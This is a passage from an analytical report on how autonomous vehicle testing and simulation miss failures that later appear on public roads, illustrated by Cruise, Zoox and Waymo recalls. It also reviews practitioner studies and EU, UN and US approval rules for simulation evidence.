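Even coverage is better if the failures are in the rarer type, and worse if they are in the common one. Hauer and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can show random testing to be inferior unless the tester chooses the types with some idea of where failures are likely. Testers of driving systems often have such an idea, because unusual situations are harder to learn from data, so there is a reasonable case for spreading tests out.

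There is little direct evidence that higher coverage reveals more failures. The studies of highD and of scenario trees measured the coverage of recordings and did not test a driving system. SCOUT's results are about labelling. Code coverage did not predict failures in the end-to-end model InterFuser. The best evidence in favour comes from SafePlanner, whose starting scenarios systematically covered the planner's behaviour. Even without the search, these scenarios revealed more distinct faults than random sampling did, but only about three more, and in a single planner.

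Coverage also stops being informative once developers have fixed every fault that a test suite finds. The system is then free only of the faults those tests can detect, a problem that Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call the pesticide paradox. The suite's coverage score does not change as the faults are fixed.

No published study appears to show that higher coverage before release predicts fewer crashes afterwards. Testing this would require coverage scores and crash rates for many software versions. Researchers would have to compare versions with similar numbers of test runs, because extra runs both raise coverage and reveal faults. Without such results, any coverage threshold is a judgement. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

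## Failures that appeared on public roads

When a deployed robotaxi crashes or breaks a traffic law, testing before release did not prevent the failure. The most detailed public accounts of such failures are recall filings. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, with a history of the events and a remedy. The remedy for a robotaxi is usually a software update. Because the operator owns the cars and they all run the same software, the number of vehicles in a recall is roughly the size of the fleet, not the number of cars that failed.

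A failure can reach the road because nobody listed the situation, because the testers listed it but the simulator or the oracle got it wrong, or because an earlier fix did not cover a new version of the situation. The developer may also have known about the failure and judged it acceptable. Readers can rarely tell from the filings which of these happened, but they can narrow down the possibilities.

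### Cruise and Zoox

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

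Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a minor collision, which is sensible, but its testers probably had not considered what would happen if a person was under the car. A simulated test that ends at the first contact would not have revealed the problem, because the car dragged the person afterwards.

The other early case is much more ordinary. In May 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas. An empty Zoox robotaxi predicted that a car coming out of a driveway would pull into its lane. The car instead stopped at the edge of the road, and the robotaxi hit it.

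### Waymo's five recent recalls

Waymo has the largest fleet and the longest public record. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed five recalls.

| Recall | Date | Vehicles | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Sets off again while a school bus still shows its stop signals | Software update |
| 26E026 | Spring 2026 | 3,791 | Slows for a flooded lane but does not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, pending a final remedy |
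| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones at speed | Software update |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, pending a final remedy |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Disregards a police officer's stop signal once something hides the officer | Software update |

### School buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still extended.

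Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off.

The courtesy feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, so the fault came from an interaction between prediction and planning. Testing either part alone could easily miss it. A closed-loop test with a stopped bus could have found it, but only if the oracle checked whether the car obeyed the stop arm. An oracle that checked only for collisions would have reported no failures, because none of the events involved one.

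The fault was common enough to find in simulation. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to it. The company's chief safety officer said in January that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If "thousands" means 2,000, the fleet received about one such citation per 1,200 encounters. By the rule of three, 3,600 simulated encounters that matched real ones would have had a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. Waymo can run that many quickly. Either it didn't, or the simulated encounters differed from real ones in a way that mattered, or it saw the failures and released the software anyway. The filing doesn't include enough information to tell which.

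Waymo updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". It did not describe the validation, and the violations continued. The Austin school district reported five more to NHTSA that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have had the old software because the rollout was gradual, but that can't explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. Between early December and late January, the total number of violations rose from 20 to 23 in Austin and from six to nine in Atlanta.

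The fault described in the filing may not have been the only one. Waymo's engineers found it while investigating "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that the rate had not been zero before. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025), several months before the software that Waymo blamed. Austin alone had issued 20 citations by early December, more than the 12 that Waymo linked to the fault. The encounters also varied. In the one that prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry in October 2025, the car came from a side street, stopped, and then drove round the front of the bus close to children getting off.

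The update may therefore have fixed the fault that Waymo diagnosed but left others in place. The new software could have passed a replay of all 12 known events and still have driven past buses in other situations.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The period after the update was a year and the period before it only a few months, so this does not show that the cars got worse. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a violation can be cited only if a person or a camera on the bus records it.

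### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The failure was therefore at least partly in how the car decided to respond to the water it had detected.

Waymo had already considered floods, having shown a flooded cul-de-sac two months earlier in its demonstration of the Waymo World Model. But cars drive slowly in a cul-de-sac, and the recall concerns faster roads, where stopping in the lane is also dangerous. The software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping, though this is a guess, because Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank.

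The recall covers software going back to March 2022. Unlike the school-bus fault, this one may have been present for years before a car encountered deep water on a fast road.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that kept its cars away from places and times with a high risk of floods on fast roads. NHTSA replied in May with *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which required an amended report describing the final remedy. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that same month because its cars were entering flooded streets. Such limits depend on predicting where water will collect, so they can fail even when the car drives well.

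### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened driverless freeway service to the public in 2025. Before the launch, one of its engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), and both later caused problems.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Freeway restrictions, until it had improved how cars learn of and respond to closures |
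| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Freeway restrictions; new software from 16 June; freeway service again from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes | Limits meant to reduce exposure to closures, 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Further limits, 10–11 November; later a halt to all driverless freeway service |

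NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring events. In it, Waymo says the May entries happened because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A developer can test for the recognition failure by showing the perception software many pictures of cones, but the error in priorities appears only if the simulated scene contains a second hazard that the car could avoid by entering the closed lane.

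Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a similar description of the autumn events from the November filing, which refers to cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The closures involved cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

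California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that entered a construction zone on US 101 on 5 November and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 the next day, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. The DMV stressed that the incidents happened after Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar ones in May.

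This looks like a fix that did not generalise, and the Interstate 280 incident suggests how that can happen. The patrol cars were conducting a traffic break, in which officers zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this improvement applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a road with no construction, so the June rule would not have helped here if it really had that condition.

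It is also possible that the June update worked on most closures. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly, so the eleven entries between October and November could be 11% of 100 closures or about 0.1% of 10,000.

The entries also came in groups, with five in one day, then seven, then three. Unlike human drivers, cars with the same software tend to repeat one another's mistakes at the same row of cones. If all seven cars on 18 May met the same closure, they are closer to one observation than to seven, and estimates that treat every mile or every car as independent will understate the uncertainty.

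### The officer behind the traffic

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove in and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. The company has identified no other collision with this cause, and it finished updating the fleet in early November.

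Here the car recognised the signal and obeyed it at first, so it would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. The simulation would have exposed the fault only if it continued until something blocked the car's view. The scene doesn't need realistic graphics or an unusual object. A tester could script it in an afternoon, but would first have to think of the order of events.

### Few of the situations were new

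Waymo's engineers are unlikely to have entirely overlooked the kinds of situation behind its five recalls. School buses, floods, roadworks and police officers would be on any tester's list. The tests missed more specific cases, such as an officer who gives a signal and is then hidden by traffic. A coarse measure of coverage would have counted all five situations as covered.

This is some evidence against the idea that surprises on the road are mostly exotic. It is weaker than it looks, because a failure is more likely to lead to a recall if it recurs or clearly breaks a law. Many different one-off mistakes might lead to no recall. In San Francisco, for example, Waymos shut down during a power outage and others disrupted traffic around the Fourth of July fireworks, but neither problem is among the five recalls. The power outage also affected many cars at once, which a simulation with a single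 ego vehicle can't reproduce.

The repeated failures at closed lanes fit one part of Koopman's heavy-tail argument, the worry that each fix removes fewer future surprises than the developer expects. They provide little evidence about the other part, which concerns how many kinds of surprise there are.

### The crash record

Waymo's overall crash record is nevertheless good. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By August 2026 the fleet had driven more than 200 million miles without a human at the wheel.

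Waymo calculated these figures itself, but outside checks mostly agree with them. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Los Angeles Times reporters found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026), although this does not compare Waymo with human drivers. These checks are not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo.

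Raw crash counts are much less useful than crash rates. Waymos were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by mid-November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo also has by far the most robotaxis there, so the count doesn't show whether its cars are more dangerous than others. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymos tripled in 2025 as the company added cars.

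Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare. Robotaxi operators have to report many minor contacts that human drivers would never mention to the police, which makes robotaxis look worse unless the analyst adjusts the human figures. Comparing only serious crashes is fairer because they are harder to leave unreported, but there are fewer of them to count. The human benchmark also needs to cover similar streets, times and weather. If Waymo suspends service during a storm and people keep driving, a benchmark that includes the storm will make Waymo look safer than it is.

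A good crash rate is compatible with all five recalls, because the rate averages over all driving and a serious weakness in one uncommon situation barely changes it. Waymo's fleet drove about 14 million miles during the seven weeks of the 12 school-bus citations. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 11 injuries over that distance. If Waymo had 82% fewer, it would have had about two. Suppose each of the 12 violations had a 1% chance of injuring a child. Together they would add 0.12 expected injuries, too few to detect in the crash rate.

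The 200 million miles are also too few to settle the question of deaths. Even with no deaths, they would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million. Only some of those miles were on freeways, where public service began about a year ago.

### What recalls cannot show about simulation

To judge how well simulation catches faults, one would want its miss rate:

miss rate = faults that reached the road ÷ (faults caught before release + faults that reached the road).

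Recalls reveal some of the faults that a simulator missed, but not how many it caught. Suppose two developers each had five faults reach the road. If one developer's simulator had caught 995 other faults and the other's had caught five, their miss rates would be 0.5% and 50%. Both developers would have the same recall record, and neither has to publish the faults its simulator caught. This calculation also leaves out faults that other methods, such as track tests, caught first.

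The count of failures is also incomplete. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and a district without such cameras might have had as many violations and counted none. Federal crash reports omit failures that don't cause a crash, such as driving through a closed lane without hitting anything. Operators may also omit facts from their reports. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging of the pedestrian.

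Comparing recalls over time or between companies can mislead. The number of vehicles in Waymo's recalls grew from 3,067 to 4,488 in a year, while the company added cities and freeways. More cars in more places will meet more rare situations even if the software improves. Recalls also depend partly on how a company decides to respond to a problem. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it chose to file a recall. A more lenient company might have changed the software without filing one, and would then have fewer recalls for the same behaviour.

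### What developers would have to disclose

For each recalled failure, a few facts would show why testing missed it.

| Fact to disclose | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Whether the tests before release included the situation, and in which versions | Whether the gap was in coverage |
| How the released software did in those tests | Whether the simulator missed the failure or the developer accepted it |
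| Whether the failure recurs when engineers rebuild the event in the simulator | Whether the simulator can reproduce it at all |
| Which variants the fix passed, and what failed later on the road | Whether the fix generalised |
| How often the cars met the situation, for each software version | The failure rate before and after the fix |
| How many faults of each type simulation caught before release | The miss rate |

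The third fact would be especially informative for the school bus failures. If Waymo's old software drives past the bus in a reconstruction, the simulator was good enough, and the tests lacked the right scenario or the right oracle. If the software waits properly, something in the simulation is wrong, and every other test it passed near a simulated school bus becomes doubtful.

NHTSA has already asked Waymo some of these questions. During its first inquiry, it requested details about similar incidents and the company's response. The recall query is meant to find what caused the incidents that occurred after the update. But it covers only one failure, and calculating a miss rate for simulation also requires data on the faults that were caught there and never reached the road.

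A developer could also publish a forecast before each release. Suppose its simulations predict one violation per 10,000 school-bus encounters, and the fleet then has 80,000 encounters in a school year. The developer should expect about eight violations. Forty would show that the simulations were badly wrong about school buses, while seven would be good evidence that they were roughly right about them. Checking the forecast doesn't require access to the simulator's code.

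## What developers and regulators accept as enough evidence

Before a driving system carries its first passengers, someone has to decide that it has been tested enough. In the European Union, the manufacturer has to convince an approval authority. In the United States, federal law mostly leaves the decision to the manufacturer. In two 2026 studies, engineers described how they approach this decision, and neither study found an agreed threshold.

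### What engineers at one carmaker wanted to know

Song and colleagues worked with one large carmaker, where four practitioners proposed twelve open questions about testing. Five practitioners, only one of whom had helped write the questions, then rated them for importance and urgency. The researchers looked for papers on the two highest-rated questions and presented their findings to 21 practitioners, including testers, engineers and system architects.

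| Open question | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| How the choice between end-to-end and modular design affects testing | 4.4 |
| How to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete | 4.4 |
| How to establish a simulator's credibility and manage the reality gap | 4.2 |
| How to adapt conventional methods, such as unit tests, to end-to-end systems | 4.0 |
| How to cover the operational design domain and the long tail | 2.8 |
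| Which coverage measures define "enough testing" in closed loop | 2.8 |

With five raters, the difference between 4.4 and 4.2 is one point from one person, so the order at the top means little. The gap between the top and the bottom is harder to dismiss. It is odd that the long tail came last when so much research is about it, and Song and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps these engineers have dealt with the long tail for years, while end-to-end systems are now disrupting their existing methods.

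The researchers selected 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen describe ways to generate critical scenarios. Only one addresses completeness, by learning from recordings how the parameters of a manoeuvre vary together and then generating plausible variants. The researchers included only papers explicitly about end-to-end systems, so they left out more general research on coverage. Even so, the selected papers give engineers little help in deciding when they have tested enough.

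The company's engineers already used techniques similar to subset simulation, and they were working on scenarios at the edge of what a car can physically handle, where a small difference in braking decides the outcome. They also took seriously a paper that put a misleading pattern on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt, because they had seen clothing colours cause the perception system to miss part or all of a pedestrian.

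They had several doubts:

- **Realism.** One method alters individual pixels across a video, and the practitioners questioned whether a real camera would ever record such a change. They also found some scenarios from reinforcement learning hard to interpret.
- **Dimensions.** Even simple situations need many parameters, and it was unclear to them which ones the papers had included.
- **Tools.** Many of the company's scenarios are recorded logs that engineers can't freely search or modify. A fuzzer that wants the pedestrian to set off 3 m later can't use a scenario that only plays back.

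The last obstacle is mundane, but it could keep a good search algorithm out of use for years.

### How nine companies decide to stop

*In the Driver's Seat* reports interviews of about an hour each with nine experts from nine companies in six countries. The experts said that test plans depend on the function, its requirements and the available equipment. Parking, for example, needs different scenarios and pass criteria from motorway driving. Eight of the nine described testing in stages, from software to the whole vehicle, though teams may return to earlier stages when the software changes.

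Developers move tests into simulation where they can, because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. They keep physical tests for hardware faults, communication delays and sensor effects. One interviewee said that a learned model can behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it for the car's computer. A simulator running the original model would be testing slightly different software from the version in the car.

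Their reasons for stopping varied, and each has a weakness.

| Reason to stop testing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The system meets requirements set before the tests | Situations that no requirement mentions |
| Performance and coverage measures reach a target | Why that target is high enough |
| Behaviour stays as expected over enough miles | Failures too rare to appear in those miles |
| The system passes certification scenarios | Everything outside a fixed minimum |
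| The system compares well with human drivers | Whether the comparison is fair |
| Experienced engineers judge the evidence sufficient | How anyone else could check |
| Time or money runs out | Whatever remains untested |

Mileage is the easiest criterion to evaluate. One interviewee described releasing a system in stages, each with a mileage target. The rule of three can be used to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after a given distance without failures, although a software update may restart the mileage count. Another interviewee said it was hard to know how much road data would show that a system is mature.

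Teams short on time or equipment may also have to accept known limitations. Some failures on public roads may therefore be ones that testing had already found, though an outsider would easily assume that simulation had missed them.

The interviewees named 13 problems. They had partial remedies for many, such as adding road data to their scenario collections, but no general solution for failures that engineers can't reproduce, for setting acceptance criteria or for arguing that learned systems are safe. One interviewee described using an assurance case, which breaks a claim such as "this car is safe enough" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Tests can support the claim that a car travelling at 50 km/h stops for a pedestrian, but they can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

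Samples this small can show that a practice or problem exists, but not how common it is. If one company in ten used a particular stopping rule, a random sample of nine would miss it 39% of the time. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts, so this sample wasn't random, and none of the nine worked in the United States. They relied on what people told them and didn't inspect test records. Both studies report that nobody has a good way to show completeness, but they share two authors, so this is weaker confirmation than two unconnected teams would provide.

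### Audit, simulation, track and road

Because no single test is sufficient, regulators have asked for several kinds of evidence. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments negotiate vehicle rules, and its *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed global regulation on automated driving. The proposal combines an audited safety management system with virtual, track and road tests, and requires a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can drive safely. For the pedestrian who steps out, each part would contribute roughly as follows.

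| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether the developer has a routine for adding new hazards, such as pedestrians who hesitate | Whether the car brakes |
| Simulation | The result for thousands of distances and speeds | Errors in the simulator |
| Track test | Whether the real sensors and brakes stop the car for a dummy | All but a few combinations |
| Road test | How the car drives near ordinary pedestrians | Emergencies, which nobody can safely stage |

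According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a driverless vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance.

### How a simulator passes the EU's credibility assessment

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 sets out such criteria in detail. The United Nations includes similar criteria in an annex to its rules for driver assistance, where a human remains responsible for the car. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to do the following.

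1. Decide how much scrutiny each model needs, based on how badly an error could hurt someone and how strongly the model influences the result. A brake model would need the full assessment.
2. Define what the simulator is for, with its assumptions, its limits and the scenarios it can represent. The manufacturer must also justify how far simulated and real results may differ.
3. Document the staff's competence, the data and the software versions, so that an assessor can trace every result to the simulator that produced it.
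4. Check the code and the size of numerical errors, and look for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic.
5. Vary the inputs to find which ones affect the results most.
6. Compare simulated results with real measurements, such as detection rates or the moment when braking starts, and show that they agree within the chosen threshold.
7. Estimate the remaining uncertainty in the inputs and models, carry it through to the results and add a safety margin where necessary.

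The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the handbook and may run physical tests of its own.

Uncertainty about the real car's reaction time and braking can change which simulated passes count as evidence. Suppose measurements show that the car takes 0.4 to 0.6 s to react and brakes at 6.5 to 7.5 m/s². With the midpoints of those ranges, the simulated car needs 20.7 m to stop from 50 km/h. With the worst values it needs 23.2 m, so a simulated pass should count only if the car stops with at least 2.5 m to spare. If a pedestrian starts crossing when the car is 25 m away, the simulated car stops with 4.3 m to spare, which is enough. If the pedestrian starts when the car is 22 m away, the margin is only 1.3 m, and the manufacturer shouldn't use that run as evidence of safety even though the simulator reports no collision.

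The regulation also requires that engineers can rerun random models with identical results. Given its flaky results, CARLA would need work to meet this.

The regulation sets no general figure for how closely simulation must match reality. This is sensible, because an error of half a metre matters much more in an emergency stop than on an empty road, but the manufacturer must then propose a threshold and the authority must judge it. A harder requirement is that the comparison scenarios must be sufficient to show that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No finite set of comparisons can guarantee this. In the small-car experiment, for example, the errors changed from one room to another.

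### What simulation cannot replace in the EU

Approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness physical tests, including lane keeping, cut-ins and a pedestrian crossing the road at 5 km/h, wherever they fit the operational design domain. It also chooses the combinations of speeds and other parameters, which makes it harder for developers to tune a car to the tests.

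The minimum list for the EU tests includes an officer's signal to stop and roadworks marked with cones, both situations in which Waymo's cars later failed in the United States. The EU tests would not necessarily have caught those failures. One car, for example, obeyed a police officer's signal at first but did not retain it.

Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must report every year and show that their performance is consistent with the assessment made before release. These reports go to authorities and the Commission, so outsiders may never learn how accurate the simulations were.

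The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change the simulation requirements. The amendment allowed unlimited production of vehicles with automated valet parking. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

### The UN's global rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted the same requirements in two votes, under two treaties with different members. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in other member countries without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

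The regulation under the 1958 agreement, which will become Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, although WAM had reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month. Blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13. That seems unlikely because the countries that voted in June were unanimous, so the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027.

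What "credible" means in practice was still partly under negotiation this year. In June, UNECE listed a proposal that manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was a draft, with a refined version due in September. Without such guidance, two authorities could interpret "credible" very differently, and under mutual recognition a manufacturer might apply to the more lenient one.

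### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a driving system before it goes on sale. If a safety defect appears, a recall follows. States can still restrict driverless cars. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and its DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026.

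NHTSA leads the US delegation to the UN forum, according to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), but has no comparable US rules yet. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was still developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave. Under a rulemaking plan published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA would first ask for public comment and expects eventually to use tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

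Repeatable tests can be less useful if everyone knows the exact test in advance. A developer could tune a car for a pedestrian who always sets off at 25 m, much as research groups can tune models for a public benchmark. The EU authority partly avoids this problem by choosing the parameters itself, and it records them so that others can repeat the test later.

Two bills would require more evidence from manufacturers.

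- The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case covering the system's design, its operational design domain and its crash avoidance, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026). Manufacturers would also report serious crashes and quarterly mileage, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates.
- A truck bill released in May 2026 would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that manufacturers would then certify, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones.

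The value of a safety case depends on how well it is scrutinized. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026) reports that the trade association for small-business truckers opposed the SELF DRIVE Act in March because it would allow driverless trucks without independent safety verification. The objection seems strongest for simulation, where a manufacturer can choose the scenarios, the simulator and the pass criteria. EU approval requires someone outside the company to read the manufacturer's documents, but the authority still depends heavily on them.

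### Proof of safety or preparation for the road

In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London describes simulation as an essential pillar of the safety case under the UN rules. London works for rFpro, which makes driving simulators, so he has an interest in this view, but the rules do require simulation alongside physical tests. Siemens, which also sells simulation software, says virtual tests can either provide statistical confidence in parts of a system or find difficult scenarios to repeat on a track or road. It warns that the models represent reality only coarsely, so somebody has to assess whether they can stand in for it.

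The argument for counting simulated results as proof is that only simulation can test large numbers of emergencies. Staging thousands of near misses with real pedestrians, or waiting for them to happen, would put people at risk. If simulation counted only as preparation, the evidence on emergencies before release would come largely from track tests, which are realistic but far too few to measure a low failure rate.

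The argument against accepting simulation as enough evidence is that a simulator is trustworthy only where someone has compared it with reality, and those comparisons are scarcest for rare events. Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often each situation occurs in traffic, which even a perfect model of the car can't provide.

The disagreement is largely about whether a simulator that was accurate in the scenarios checked will be accurate in others. An authority can partly test this by choosing new scenarios after the manufacturer has finished validating its simulator, asking for the predicted stopping distances, and then running the scenarios on a track. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the simulator is reliable in similar scenarios, but not in situations that no track can reproduce.

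The UN negotiators have been discussing a related step, confirmatory testing, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's results. A proposal in SAE's *ADS* (2026) says these tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing. According to UNECE, another proposal would let the assessor run the tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. An assessor using the manufacturer's simulator would catch a misreported result or a scenario the manufacturer left out, but would miss brakes that are too strong in the simulator, because the assessor's virtual car would have the same brakes.
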